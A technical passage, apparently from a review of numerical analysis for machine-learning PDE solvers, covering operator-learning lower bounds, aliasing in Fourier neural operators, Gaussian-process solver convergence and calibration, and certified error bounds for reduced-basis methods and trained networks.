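The proof resembles the example of the PINN with a steep drop between two sample points. Suppose first that d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each input, so the N training inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube. For at least half of the points in the cube, by volume, each training input differs from the point by more than N^(−1/d)/4 in at least one coordinate.

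An operator that is zero except for a small bump around such a position outputs zero for every training input. So does the operator with the negative bump. Any method must therefore return the same answer for both, and its error on at least one of them is at least as large as the bump itself. With N training inputs, a bump of height 1 that fills a fraction 1/N of the cube has an L^p size of N^(−1/p), which is 0.01 for N = 10,000 and p = 2.

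The bump has to belong to the class, and a network with bounded parameters can't make a narrow bump arbitrarily steep. Narrower bumps must therefore be lower, which weakens the bound to β ≤ 1/p + 1/d. For p = 2, this upper limit is 0.83 in three dimensions and 0.51 in a hundred. When the inputs are functions, d can be arbitrarily large, so the 1/d term disappears.

The theorem covers every method that learns from N input–output pairs, including methods that choose the next input after seeing earlier outputs. Derivatives of the operator at the training inputs would not help, since the bump's derivatives are zero there too. Grohs and colleagues conclude that the barrier is the limited information in the data, not the network's ability to represent the operator.

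#### How much the limit matters in practice

The limit applies to a whole class of operators, and the solution operators for heat flow or elasticity are not typically zero for nearly all inputs. The string problem is much easier because its solution depends linearly on the load. On a grid of 85 points, the operator is an 85 × 85 matrix, and the solutions for 85 independent loads determine it completely. This helps explain how Kovachki, Li and colleagues could reach a relative error of 10⁻⁷ with 1,000 examples.

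The theorem limits how fast the guaranteed error can fall as N grows, but its lower bound on that error may be tiny for a realistic N. In 20 dimensions, for example, the bump used in the proof fills only about a millionth of 1/N of the cube. The proof also relies on a special property of ReLU. Popular FNO implementations use GeLU, a smoother activation for which no such theorem exists yet.

Positive results again depend on the structure of the equation. For linear elliptic equations, Chandramoorthy and colleagues cite a method whose error falls exponentially with the number of training solutions, if the user can choose random inputs and obtain exact solutions for them. But learning some Lipschitz operators, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, requires exponentially many examples.

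For the equations with stable spectral schemes, Chandramoorthy and colleagues prove that the number of examples an FNO needs to reach error ε grows only as a power of 1/ε. If the nonlinear term is a polynomial, as in Allen–Cahn, this power depends mainly on the smoothness of the inputs and the dimension of the region. Other smooth nonlinear terms generally give slower convergence. Even so, the number of examples can grow quickly. If the error fell as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of examples, reducing it tenfold would take 10,000 times as many. Like most of the PINN theorems, this one does not account for the optimization error.

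### What a finer grid can and cannot fix

An FNO's parameters belong to waves and channels, not to grid points, so the same trained network can run on different grids. Trautner, Lanthaler and Stuart (2024), in *Discretization Error of Fourier Neural Operators*, split the error of the network on a given grid into two parts:

- the model error, which is the difference between the true operator and the FNO with exact integrals
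- the discretization error, which is the difference between the FNO with exact integrals and the FNO on the grid

Refining the grid reduces only the discretization error. The output converges to that of the exact FNO, a property known as discretization convergence, but not to the solution of the PDE. Suppose the model error is 5% and the discretization error is 1% on a grid with 64 points in each direction. If the discretization error falls by a factor of four each time the number of points in each direction doubles, the bound on the total error falls from 6% to 5.25% at 128 points and 5.06% at 256, but never goes below 5%.

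Subedi and Tewari (2024), in *Controlling Statistical, Discretization, and Truncation Errors in Learning Fourier Linear Operators*, also separate the effect of the training data from other sources of error. They study a single Fourier layer without an activation function and fit it by least squares, which avoids the training difficulties of a full FNO. The layer's error has a statistical part from the limited number of examples, a truncation part from the cutoff on Fourier modes, and a discretization part from the grid. They bound all three from above and below.

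#### Two inputs that look the same on eight points

The discretization error comes from aliasing, in which a fast wave has the same values on the grid as a slower one. Take the eight grid points 0, 1/8, 2/8, …, 7/8 on a periodic interval of length 1, and add to any input u the perturbation

p(x) = 0.1 · (1 − cos(16πx)).

It is zero at all eight points and rises to 0.2 halfway between them. Its average over the interval is 0.1.

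Suppose the true operator replaces the input with its average. An FNO layer can do this by keeping only the zero-frequency component. With exact integrals, adding p to the input u raises the output by 0.1 everywhere. On the eight-point grid, u and u + p have identical values, so the output does not change. Any method that reads only these eight values, including a classical solver, must therefore be wrong by at least 0.05 for one of the two inputs. On 16 points, p alternates between 0 and 0.2, so its grid average is exactly 0.1.

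In general, the average over N grid points differs from the true average by the sum of the function's Fourier coefficients at all nonzero multiples of N. For p and N = 8, the coefficients at frequencies 8 and −8 are −0.05 each, which sum to −0.1. The proof in *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026) uses this formula for a different architecture. The error is small for smooth inputs on a fine grid because their Fourier coefficients fall quickly as frequency increases. The perturbation p is technically smooth, but its second derivative reaches 253.

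#### Aliasing inside the network

Restricting the inputs to slow waves removes this ambiguity. On eight points, the grid values determine any function made of waves with frequencies up to 3, and p is not such a function. But the activation function creates new frequencies inside the network. For example, squaring cos(6πx), which has frequency 3, gives

½ + ½ cos(12πx).

The new wave has frequency 6. On the eight grid points, it has the same values as cos(4πx), which has frequency 2. If the next layer keeps frequencies up to 3, the exact network passes on the constant ½, while the network on the grid passes on ½ + ½ cos(4πx). The two differ by up to ½, even though the grid represented the original input perfectly.

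*Representation Equivalent Neural Operators* (2023) defines a class of networks that avoid this problem because computing with the grid values is equivalent to computing with the functions themselves. In the squaring example, one can interpolate to 13 points, square the values there, remove the frequencies above 3 and return to eight points. The result is exact because 13 points are enough for frequencies up to 6. ReLU and GeLU create infinitely many frequencies, so this procedure reduces their aliasing but can't remove it entirely. Convolutional neural operators use this procedure, and Trautner and colleagues describe them as not strictly free of aliasing.

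#### How fast the discretization error falls

Trautner and colleagues prove a convergence rate for ordinary FNOs. If the inputs have s square-integrable derivatives, with s greater than d/2, the discretization error is at most

C · N^(−s)

for all inputs in a compact set, where N is the number of grid points in each direction. The activation functions must be smooth, the parameters bounded, and N more than twice the cutoff. With s = 2, doubling N divides the bound by four.

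The proof tracks the aliasing error from layer to layer. It has to show that each layer's output stays smooth, because a less smooth output would increase the aliasing error in the next layer. The theorem therefore excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

For a trained network, this looks like a classical a priori bound, because the proof gives a formula for C and the user knows the parameters. However, the smoothness estimate contains a factor of k^(ds/2) for each layer, where k is the cutoff. With k = 12, d = 2 and s = 2, the factor is 144 and the product over five layers is about 60 billion, so only the rate is useful in practice.

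Trautner and colleagues tested this rate on FNOs with random weights and two-dimensional inputs of varying smoothness. They used grids of 32 to 1,024 points in each direction, with a 2,048-point grid as the reference. With GeLU, the error fell at almost exactly the rate the theorem predicts, and it was smaller than the theorem's constant suggests. With the standard random weights, the error decreased from layer to layer, but multiplying the weights by ten made it increase.

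Two common design choices slowed convergence. With ReLU, the error after the first layer fell no faster than about N^(−1.5), even for smoother inputs. Many FNOs also receive the coordinates of each grid point as an extra input. The coordinates jump from 1 back to 0 at the edge of the periodic region, and when they were included, the error never fell as fast as 1/N. Using periodic functions of the coordinates instead, such as sines and cosines, avoids the jump.

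Trautner and colleagues also trained an FNO to compute the gradient of a function. Taking a gradient makes a function rougher, while FNO layers preserve smoothness. As the grid became finer, the network's output converged to a limit at the rate expected from the smoothness of the input, but it was visibly smoother than the true gradient. A user who checked the network only by comparing grids, as one does with a classical solver, would see the output converge without learning that it was wrong.

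### Running a trained network on a finer grid

A neural operator can run on grids other than the one it was trained on, but training fits the network as it behaves on the training grid, including its aliasing errors. This is a problem for super-resolution, which is the hope of training on coarse solutions, which take little compute to produce, and then obtaining fine detail by running the network on a finer grid.

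In the squaring example, suppose the correct output is the constant ½ and the network is trained on eight points. The network can learn the offset −½ cos(4πx), which cancels the false wave and brings the training error to zero. On 16 points the false wave disappears but the offset remains, so the output is wrong by up to ½. Refining the grid makes the result worse, although the output still converges to a limit as the grid becomes finer. The example is artificial, but it shows that a low error on the training grid does not guarantee a low error on a finer one.

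*Spectral Neural Operators* (2022) reports a test of super-resolution in which neural operators were trained on a grid of 100 points and then run on a grid of 300 points, on inputs with higher frequencies than those in training. The error increased sharply as the frequencies moved further from the training range, and no super-resolution occurred. The finer grid could represent the new frequencies, but the training examples contained no information about how the operator treats them. Because the test changed both the inputs and the grid, it does not show how much of the error came from aliasing.

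Trautner and colleagues took FNOs trained on solutions of an elliptic PDE and varied only the grid. As the grid was refined, the discretization error fell slightly faster than the theory predicts, perhaps because the trained network smooths its input. On coarse grids, trained networks followed the theory less closely. Their relative test error was just under 5%, so there was little to gain from refining the grid once the discretization error was far below that.

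The same reasoning applies during training. The model error is large early on, so a finer grid would add little accuracy. Trautner and colleagues started on a 32 × 32 grid and doubled the resolution whenever the validation error had not improved for 40 passes through the training data, ending at 128 × 128. This substantially reduced the training time.

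## Convergence rates and posterior uncertainty in Gaussian-process solvers

A Gaussian-process solver needs no solved examples, and under certain assumptions its error goes to zero at a known rate as the user adds points. This makes it more like a classical method than a trained neural operator, whose model error remains when the grid is refined. The common claim that machine-learning solvers have no a priori theory is therefore wrong for this family. Batlle, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove such a rate for nonlinear equations in *Error Analysis of Kernel/GP Methods for Nonlinear and Parametric PDEs*, and they cite error analyses from the 1990s of closely related methods for linear equations.

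The solver also returns a variance at every point, which the theorem does not cover. This variance bounds the error only if the user knows something about the true solution.

### From a prior to an answer

For the string, the solver conditions a Gaussian prior with mean zero and kernel k(x, x′) on n + 2 values, those of −u″ at the n chosen points and of u at both ends. Differentiation is linear, so under this prior the values of −u″ are Gaussian too, and differentiating k gives their covariances. Let K be the matrix of covariances among the n + 2 values, c(x) the list of their covariances with u(x), and y the list of what the load and the boundary conditions require them to be. The standard formulas for conditioning a Gaussian then give

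m(x) = c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

s(x)² = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ c(x).

The mean m is the answer, and s is the stated standard deviation.

An example with one condition illustrates the formulas. The prior is u(x) = a sin(πx) + b sin(3πx), where a and b are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 1/81, so u vanishes at both ends of the interval [0, 1]. The equation is −u″ = π² sin(πx), whose true solution is sin(πx), and the solver imposes it only at the midpoint. There u = a − b and −u″ = π²(a − 9b), so the condition is a − 9b = 1. Conditioning changes the mean of u at the midpoint from 0 to 0.989, close to the true value of 1, and reduces its standard deviation from about 1 to 0.098. Some uncertainty remains because one equation cannot determine both a and b.

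Probabilistic numerical methods treat a numerical computation as statistical inference in this way, and they can impose the equation on regions as well as at points. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (Weiland and Hennig, 2026) imposes it on cells. The change in what a cell holds must equal what flows in, minus what flows out, plus what the source inside the cell adds. Finite-volume codes, the standard tool in computational fluid dynamics, use the same balance because it conserves mass and energy. For the string, this balance sets the drop in slope across a cell equal to the total load on the cell.

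#### Nonlinear equations

For an equation such as −u″ + u³ = f, conditioning no longer gives a Gaussian, because the cube of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian. In *Solving and Learning Nonlinear PDEs with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) instead look for the most probable function, the one with the smallest kernel norm among those that satisfy the equation at the chosen points. This function is the mean m when the equation is linear, but it generally differs from the mean of the conditioned distribution when the equation is nonlinear.

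They find it by Gauss–Newton iteration. Given a current guess v, they replace u³ with its tangent at v, which is v³ + 3v²(u − v). This turns the equation into

−u″ + 3v²u = f + 2v³,

which is linear in u. The formula for m solves it, the result becomes the next guess, and the process repeats. In their tests it took between 2 and 10 iterations. For the two-dimensional version of this equation with a smooth solution, the L² error fell from 0.048 with 300 random points to 0.0000003 with 2,400.

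The minimization problem is not convex, so it may have more than one minimizer, and the iteration is not guaranteed in general to find one. To get a variance as well, Weiland and Hennig fit a Gaussian around the most probable function (the Laplace approximation). *Gaussian Measures Conditioned on Nonlinear Observations* (2024) studies the exact conditioned distribution and proves probabilistic counterparts of the theorem that reduces the search for the most probable function to finitely many unknowns.

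### The convergence rate

The proof by Batlle and colleagues relies on the fact that the solver's answer m has the smallest kernel norm, ‖m‖ₖ, among all functions that meet the conditions the solver imposes. The true solution u satisfies the equation everywhere, so it also meets those conditions. Therefore ‖m‖ₖ is at most ‖u‖ₖ, however many points the user adds.

The residual of m is zero at all the chosen points. Between points that are close together, such a function can be large only if its derivatives are very large. If it has γ square-integrable derivatives, its L² norm is at most a constant times h^γ times the size of those derivatives, where h is the fill distance. The kernel norms of m and u limit the derivatives, and a stability estimate converts the residual into an error. The result is

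‖m − u‖ ≤ C · h^γ · ‖u‖ₖ.

For a second-order equation and a kernel whose functions have s square-integrable derivatives, γ is s − 2. With s = 4, halving the spacing divides the bound by four. Batlle and colleagues quote the faster rate h^s for the L² error in their introduction, but the theorem gives h^(s−2) at best, because forming the residual takes two derivatives.

The ripple that caused the PINN to fail is not a problem for the Gaussian-process solver. With points at 0.01, 0.02 and so on, the answer would still satisfy every condition if 5 sin(100πx) were added to it. But the ripple's fourth derivative reaches 49 billion, so a norm that includes derivatives up to fourth order rules it out. The ordinary PINN loss contains no such norm. The least-squares version of kernel collocation, which Ling and colleagues adapted to networks, relied on an inverse inequality for the same purpose.

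#### Which assumptions a user can check

The theorem holds if the kernel is smooth enough, the true solution belongs to the kernel's function space, and the equation is stable.

Kernel smoothness is easy to check because the user picks the kernel. A common choice is the Matérn family, with smoothness parameter ν. In d dimensions, the functions in its space have ν + d/2 square-integrable derivatives. A second-order equation needs more than 2 + d/2 such derivatives, so ν must exceed 2, which rules out the Matérn-3/2 kernel but allows the standard Matérn-5/2.

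The theorem assumes that the true solution belongs to the kernel's space, which can be hard to check because the solution is unknown, though sometimes the problem data are enough to decide. For the string, u″ = −f, so u has two more derivatives than the load. If the load switches on abruptly at one point, u″ jumps there, and u has slightly fewer than 2.5 square-integrable derivatives, counting fractional ones. The theorem needs a kernel space with more than 2.5, so no admissible kernel's space contains this solution. The finite-element bound (h/π)²‖f‖ still holds for the same load. In two dimensions, an inward-pointing corner in the domain also violates the assumption. The solver may well converge in such cases, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

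The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²), imposes an especially strong smoothness assumption, since its reproducing kernel Hilbert space contains only infinitely smooth functions. Chen and colleagues warn that the method can perform arbitrarily badly, even for a linear equation, if the kernel is poorly matched to the solution.

Stability is a property of the PDE, and the user has to find a theorem that establishes it. Such theorems are standard for linear elliptic equations. Batlle and colleagues also verify stability for flow through a porous medium with an added nonlinear term, if this term changes slowly enough with u. The stability constant becomes part of C, so the amplification near resonance and the exponential growth in the Allen–Cahn estimate weaken this bound as much as they weaken the PINN bound.

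This is the weaker kind of a priori bound. Even a user who can verify all three assumptions learns only the convergence rate, because the constant C and the norm ‖u‖ₖ remain unknown, and the bound applies only once h is below some unspecified threshold.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and an exact minimizer. Batlle and colleagues report from experience, without proof, that 2 to 5 Gauss–Newton iterations are typically enough. As the points move closer together, the matrix K becomes nearly singular, so users add a small number to its diagonal to keep the computation stable. The solution then satisfies the conditions only approximately. In single precision, Chen and colleagues had to add larger numbers, and the error visibly levelled off.

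#### Many dimensions

With N evenly spread points in d dimensions, h is roughly N^(−1/d), so the error bound falls as N^(−γ/d). Random points give the same rate up to a logarithm. For γ = 2, reducing the bound tenfold takes 10 times as many points in two dimensions, 1,000 times in six and 10 billion times in twenty. Smoothness can offset this. If γ is at least d/2, the bound falls about as fast as 1/√N or faster. In twenty dimensions, however, that requires γ of at least 10, and the constant may also grow with the dimension.

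Batlle and colleagues tested a Gaussian-process solver on a nonlinear elliptic equation with a smooth solution in two to six dimensions. The error fell faster than 1/√N in every dimension, and it was smaller when the solution varied more slowly. They also computed one value of the solution of a 100-dimensional equation from optimal control, using 2,000 random paths. The relative error was 0.26%, compared with 0.17% for a published neural network.

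The smoothness of the solution may explain why such a hard-looking problem was manageable. The kernel's length scale sets the distance over which the solution is assumed to vary. The error was 22% with a length scale of 10 and fell to 0.26% only at 100 or more, so the solution must be very smooth. Batlle and colleagues conclude that high accuracy in many dimensions may show only that the test problem was easy. The same caution applies to neural networks that appear to avoid the curse of dimensionality.

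They also extend the method to equations with adjustable parameters, such as the coefficients of a material. The parameters become extra coordinates, and the solver imposes the equation at chosen combinations of position and parameter values. One computation then covers a range of inputs, so the solver is a surrogate in the full sense. With p parameters, the dimension in the convergence rate rises from d to d + p. In a one-dimensional test with two to six parameters, accuracy depended strongly on p. It improved significantly in the higher-dimensional cases when the kernel accounted for the smaller influence of the later parameters.

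### What the posterior variance measures

The formula for s(x)² contains the kernel and the positions of the points but not the load values y. In the one-condition example, a load 1,000 times as large gives a mean of 989, while the true value is 1,000. The stated standard deviation is still 0.098, so the error is about 110 standard deviations.

Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, explain what s measures when a Gaussian process interpolates exact function values. It is the largest error at x over all functions with a kernel norm of at most 1. The same holds for linear PDEs with a fixed kernel, and it follows that

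|m(x) − u(x)| ≤ ‖u‖ₖ · s(x).

Multiplying the standard deviation by the norm of the true solution, ‖u‖ₖ, therefore gives a valid error bound, but this norm is normally unknown. In the example, the norm is 1 for the original load and 1,000 for the larger one, so the bounds are 0.098 and 98. The actual errors are 0.011 and 11.

For nonlinear equations, Chen and colleagues derive a similar bound with a second term. This term measures how far apart two functions can be if both satisfy the equation at the chosen points and neither has a larger norm than the true solution. Computing it requires solving another constrained optimization problem, which again involves the unknown norm.

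#### A Brownian-bridge prior

For the string problem, one choice of kernel is k(x, x′) = min(x, x′) − xx′. This is the covariance of a Brownian bridge, a continuous random walk that starts and ends at zero. It is also the problem's Green's function G. The kernel norm of u is the L² norm of its slope, so the mean is the function that meets the conditions with the smallest L² norm of slope.

Brownian paths are too rough to have second derivatives, so the solver cannot impose −u″ = f at points. It can impose the finite-element equations instead. Ten equal cells give nine equations, which determine the exact values of u at the nine interior grid points, so imposing them is equivalent to conditioning on those values at a spacing of 0.1. The posterior mean joins these values with straight lines and equals the finite-element solution.

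Halfway between two grid points, the posterior variance is h/4, so for h = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 0.158. If the true solution is sin(πx), the error is at most about 0.012, roughly 13 times smaller than the standard deviation. The guaranteed error bound is the standard deviation multiplied by the norm of the solution, which is 2.22 for sin(πx), giving a bound of about 0.35.

As the grid becomes finer, the standard deviation falls as √h and the error as h², so the ratio between them grows. At h = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.05 and the error is 0.00012, about 400 times smaller. Someone who relied on the standard deviation to choose the grid would use far more cells than necessary.

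The stated uncertainty can also be much too small. For h = 0.1, the function sin(10πx) is zero at every grid point, so the mean is zero everywhere and the error at the midpoints is 1. That error is more than six standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the prior. The guaranteed bound still holds, because the function's norm of 22.2 gives a bound of 3.5, which is larger than the error.

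The variance is too large for sin(πx) because typical functions drawn from the prior are much rougher. A Brownian path has an infinite slope norm with probability one. More generally, if a kernel's function space is infinite-dimensional, functions drawn from the prior lie outside it with probability one. But the convergence theorem requires the true solution to lie inside. A user who relies on the theorem therefore assumes that the solution belongs to a set with prior probability zero, which makes it hard to interpret s as a probability statement about that solution. *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) also notes that the true function is typically smoother than functions drawn from the prior.

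### Estimating the scale from the data

In practice, users often multiply the kernel by a scale σ² and estimate σ from the data. For N exact values, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

σ = ‖m‖ₖ / √N.

This leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the standard deviation by σ. Making the load 1,000 times as large now does the same to the standard deviation, which corrects the most obvious failure.

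Estimating σ from the data does not make the Brownian bridge well calibrated. For sin(πx) with h = 0.1, σ is 0.74 and the standard deviation at the midpoints falls to 0.117, which is still about ten times the error. With h = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.011, about 90 times the error. For sin(10πx) with h = 0.1, all the data are zero, so σ is zero and the error band has no width, although the error is 1.

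Karvonen and colleagues prove that the ratio of the error to the model's stated standard deviation grows no faster than √N, where N is the number of data points, if the true function lies in the kernel's space and is nonzero at some point that stays in the data as N grows. They describe this as becoming "slowly" overconfident at worst, and their experiments suggest that even this limit is pessimistic. For sufficiently smooth functions, such as sin(πx), the model eventually becomes underconfident.

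Karvonen and colleagues extend the result to Matérn and similar kernels when the true function is rougher than the kernel's space allows. The estimated scale σ then increases to compensate, whereas a fixed scale can leave the model significantly more overconfident. The theorems cover interpolation from exact function values with σ as the only estimated parameter, but most users also estimate the length scale. Multiplying the standard deviation by a further √N would remove the overconfidence, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this is statistically justified.

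Another option is to keep the posterior mean and refit the uncertainty band. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) does this for interpolation by leaving out data points, predicting them from the rest and fitting a more flexible distribution to the errors. It measures coverage averaged over the region, so a band can have the right average coverage and still be too narrow in one part of the region.

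### Cost and coverage in a recent solver

Solving with a dense matrix K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of conditions, so ten times as many conditions take about 1,000 times as long. Weiland and Hennig reduce this time by approximating the prior with a sparse matrix, which leaves out most links between distant points. In two dimensions, ten times as many unknowns then take about 32 times as long.

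The sparse approximation can worsen the solver's convergence rate. In a test on the string problem with the load sin(2πx), the exact solver converged at close to h² for Matérn-3/2, h³ for Matérn-5/2 and h⁴ for Matérn-7/2, so a smoother kernel had the same effect as a higher polynomial degree. Matérn-3/2 is smooth enough here because the cell conditions involve only first derivatives. With the sparse approximation, Matérn-3/2 kept its rate, but the errors for the two smoother kernels leveled off or rose on fine grids, though they were already small by then.

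Weiland and Hennig also compared their solver with a classical finite-volume code on a two-dimensional Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, using grids of 8 to 24 cells in each direction. Their solver's errors were two to three times those of the classical code, and a Gaussian-process solver that imposed the equation at points had errors about ten times as large. The classical code was orders of magnitude faster, partly because even the smaller version of their solver tracks eight quantities per cell instead of one. In a tsunami simulation on a 31 × 31 grid, their solver took about 80 seconds per time step, including about 60 to compute variances.

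The variances therefore have to be useful enough to justify most of the computing time. Weiland and Hennig tested the variances' coverage on an inverse problem, in which the solver uses a few noisy concentration measurements to infer where a contaminant enters groundwater. On one example, the solver took 2 seconds and estimated the source more accurately than a PINN, which took about 5 minutes. For the coverage test, they set the scale of the prior using ten cases with known solutions, then generated 200 random cases with ten measurements each.

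| Stated coverage | Actual coverage, concentration | Actual coverage, source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 80% |
| 90% | not given | 93% |
| 95% | 88% | about 95% |

The 95% bands for the concentration miss the true value more than twice as often as they should. The bands for the source look better on average, but are slightly too narrow at the sources and wider than necessary over most of the region. Weiland and Hennig attribute this to the prior, which spreads its uncertainty evenly while the errors occur mostly at the sources.

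This is weak evidence about numerical error, because refining the grid from 31 to 101 points in each direction left the error in the source almost unchanged, at 0.57 to 0.58. Nearly all the uncertainty came from having only ten noisy measurements. When the user knows the source and initial state exactly, the variance has to represent the discretization error alone, as in the Brownian-bridge example. For time-dependent problems, the solver keeps only the variance at each location after each step and rebuilds the correlations from the prior. Weiland and Hennig show that, to leading order, this additional approximation makes the variances too small.

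## Computing an error bound after training

Certified reduced-basis methods, a classical kind of fast surrogate, compute a guaranteed error bound very quickly for every new input. Bounds for trained networks also exist, but they take longer to compute and are often far larger than the actual error.

### Certified reduced-basis methods

These methods suit equations with a few adjustable parameters. Suppose a string has stiffness 1 on its left half and μ on its right half. The user first solves the equation on a fine mesh for, say, ten values of μ and stores the solutions. For a new μ, the surrogate applies the finite-element method with combinations of the ten stored solutions as its trial set, which means solving ten equations instead of thousands.

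Let e be the difference between the surrogate's answer and the fine-mesh solution for the new μ. Then

‖e′‖ ≤ R/α,

where R is the size of the residual in a suitable norm. The number α is the coercivity constant. It is the smallest possible ratio of ∫ (stiffness) · v′² to ∫ v′² over all functions v that vanish at both ends. For this string, α is the smaller of 1 and μ.

Computing R takes little time because the equation is a sum of two fixed parts with weights 1 and μ. The residual is therefore a weighted sum of 21 fixed terms, one from the load and two from each stored solution. The user computes the inner products between these terms once, stores them in a 21 × 21 table, and uses the table to compute R for any μ. The table stays the same size however fine the mesh is.

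For most equations α has no simple formula. *Reduced Basis method for finite volume simulations of parabolic PDEs* (2024) describes the usual remedy, the successive constraint method. For the string, the ratio is written as w₁ + μw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of ∫ v′² from the left and right halves. Minimizing over all pairs (w₁, w₂) that a function v can produce would give α exactly, but in larger problems the set of such pairs is hard to describe. Minimizing over a simpler set that contains it gives a lower bound on α. This lower bound can replace α because dividing by a smaller number only makes the error bound larger.

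In an example with load f = 1, the surrogate stores only the solution for μ = 1. For μ = 2, it returns that solution multiplied by 2/3. The bound on the slope error is 0.048, and the actual error is 0.038, or 19% of the slope's L² norm.

The bound also helps choose the stored solutions. *Certified Reduced Basis Method for Affinely Parametric Isogeometric Analysis NURBS Approximation* (2017) uses it as the main ingredient of a greedy algorithm. Such an algorithm evaluates the bound for many parameter values, solves the fine problem where the bound is largest, and adds that solution to the basis.

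This certificate bounds only the distance to the fine-mesh solution, so the error of the fine mesh must be added. Some later methods, such as the one in *Primal-Dual Reduced Basis Methods for Convex Minimization Variational Problems* (2018), bound the distance to the exact solution. Computing R quickly also requires the parameters to enter the equation only as weights on fixed terms. A network depends nonlinearly on its inputs, so its residual does not split into such terms.

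### Enclosing a network over a whole region

To certify a trained network's error, the user first computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output and its derivatives over the whole region. Substituting these limits into the PDE bounds the residual everywhere, and a stability estimate then converts the residual bound into a bound on the solution error.

Sampling the residual cannot replace the first step. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) estimated the largest residual of a published PINN that models how a contaminant spreads in groundwater. The estimate was 0.0011 with 10,000 random points and 21.09 with a million.

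The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. It does not account for how the neurons depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, then x and −x lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 0], so interval arithmetic puts their sum in [−1, 1], although the sum is always zero. CROWN instead bounds each activation function above and below by straight lines. For example, tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x when x is between 0 and 1. Because these limits are still functions of x, opposite terms can cancel.

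Eiras and colleagues extended CROWN to derivatives in a method called ∂-CROWN. If a layer computes σ(z(x)), its second derivative is σ″(z)z′² + σ′(z)z″, so bounds on z and its derivatives give bounds for the next layer. They applied this to PINNs for four equations, including Burgers and Allen–Cahn, and certified bounds on the residual and on the initial and boundary errors. They did not bound the solution error, because no method does so for PDEs in general, and compared it with the residual only empirically.

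For equations with a known stability estimate, Hillebrecht and Unger had already bounded the solution error of PINNs from such quantities. The bound is guaranteed only if the user also bounds the error of every numerical integration. Chantada, Protopapas and colleagues derived error bounds for PINNs that solve first-order ordinary differential equations in *Exact and approximate error bounds for physics-informed neural networks* (2024). For Riccati equations, which are quadratic in u, their formula gives a guaranteed bound if the residual is small enough. For other equations they truncate an infinite series, so the result may be lower than the true error. In both cases they evaluated the integrals with the trapezoidal rule on 10,000 points and did not bound its error.

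### Extending the method to neural operators

Each layer of a neural operator integrates over the whole region, so a check at grid points can miss what happens between them. For example, two inputs can agree at eight points but have different averages. Hsiang and colleagues therefore use an interval method that bounds whole functions. It divides the region into cells and, for each cell, stores limits on each hidden function's value at one end and on its slope inside. If a function is between 0.2 and 0.3 at the left end of a cell of width 0.01, and its slope is between -5 and 5, then it stays between 0.15 and 0.35 across the cell.

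They also add a guaranteed error bound to every integral. For smooth networks they use Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which with n points per cell is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1. Its error bound shrinks like 4^(−2n). For ReLU networks, or when the input may vary, they bound the error using only the slope of the integrand. If the slope is at most M on an interval of length 1 divided into Q cells, the error is at most about 0.128M/Q, or about 0.000001 when M = 10 and Q is a million.

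With these tools they first bounded how much the output can change when the input changes. For a network trained on the string problem, they let the load vary by up to 0.001 at every point. Function-space CROWN took 31 minutes to bound the resulting change in the output by 0.00047, while the interval method gave a bound of 0.0054 in about half a second. A search over 4,096 loads found a change of 0.000096, so the CROWN bound was at most about five times the true maximum. CROWN takes too long in two dimensions, so they refined the interval method to track variation inside each cell and the shared effect of the perturbation. For the Burgers equation, the two refinements together reduced the bound from 5.0 to 0.025, although either one alone left it above 3.7.

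These results concern sensitivity, not accuracy. A network that returned zero for every load would have no sensitivity at all.

### Certified and actual errors

To bound the error, Hsiang and colleagues fix one input and enclose the residual over the whole region. Plain intervals work well here because only the position varies, and the cells are tiny (33 million of them for the one-dimensional problems). Every run took less than ten minutes. The limits on the size of the residual were at most 0.0035 apart, so the residual bounds are very tight. The bounds on the solution error are much looser:

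| Equation | Error measure | Certified bound | Actual error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1D (the string) | Worst case | 0.0162 | 0.0031 | 5 |
| Poisson, 1D (the string) | L² | 0.0080 | 0.0023 | 3.4 |
| Poisson, 2D | Worst case | 0.372 | 0.0049 | 76 |
| Poisson, 2D | L² | 0.048 | 0.0021 | 23 |
| Helmholtz | Worst case | 18.03 | 0.0007 | 26,000 |
| Helmholtz | L² | 5.88 | 0.00028 | 21,000 |
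| Burgers | L² | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 430 |

The worst-case bound looks even weaker when compared with the solution itself. For the load on the string, sin(2πx) + ½ cos(4πx), the true solution reaches 0.032 in size, about twice the worst-case bound. For the same load, the a priori finite-element bound guarantees an L² error of at most 0.0008 with only ten cells, a tenth of the bound certified for the network.

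For the other three equations, the bounds are of no practical use, because a surrogate that returned zero everywhere would have a smaller error than the bound certified for the trained network. Its worst-case error would be 0.0027 on the Helmholtz problem and 0.051 on the two-dimensional Poisson problem, and its L² error would be at most 0.79 on the Burgers problem.

### Why the bounds are loose

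The residual bounds are tight, so nearly all the looseness comes from the stability estimates. These estimates must hold for every residual of a given size, including the one that causes the largest error.

The Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = f, is the earlier resonance example, here with periodic boundaries. Hsiang and colleagues chose κ² only 0.02 below (8π)², so a residual of sin(8πx) causes an error 50 times as large. The L² residual was 0.118, and multiplying it by 50 gives the bound of 5.88.

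Almost none of the residual was at the resonant frequency. If the L² error is 0.00028, the resonant part of the residual can be at most 0.02 times that, or 0.0000055. Every other wave in the residual produces an error at least 276 times smaller than itself. A certificate that treated the resonant part separately, and enclosed it precisely enough, could therefore give an L² bound below 0.001. Some of the looseness seems avoidable, though each type of equation would need a new stability estimate.

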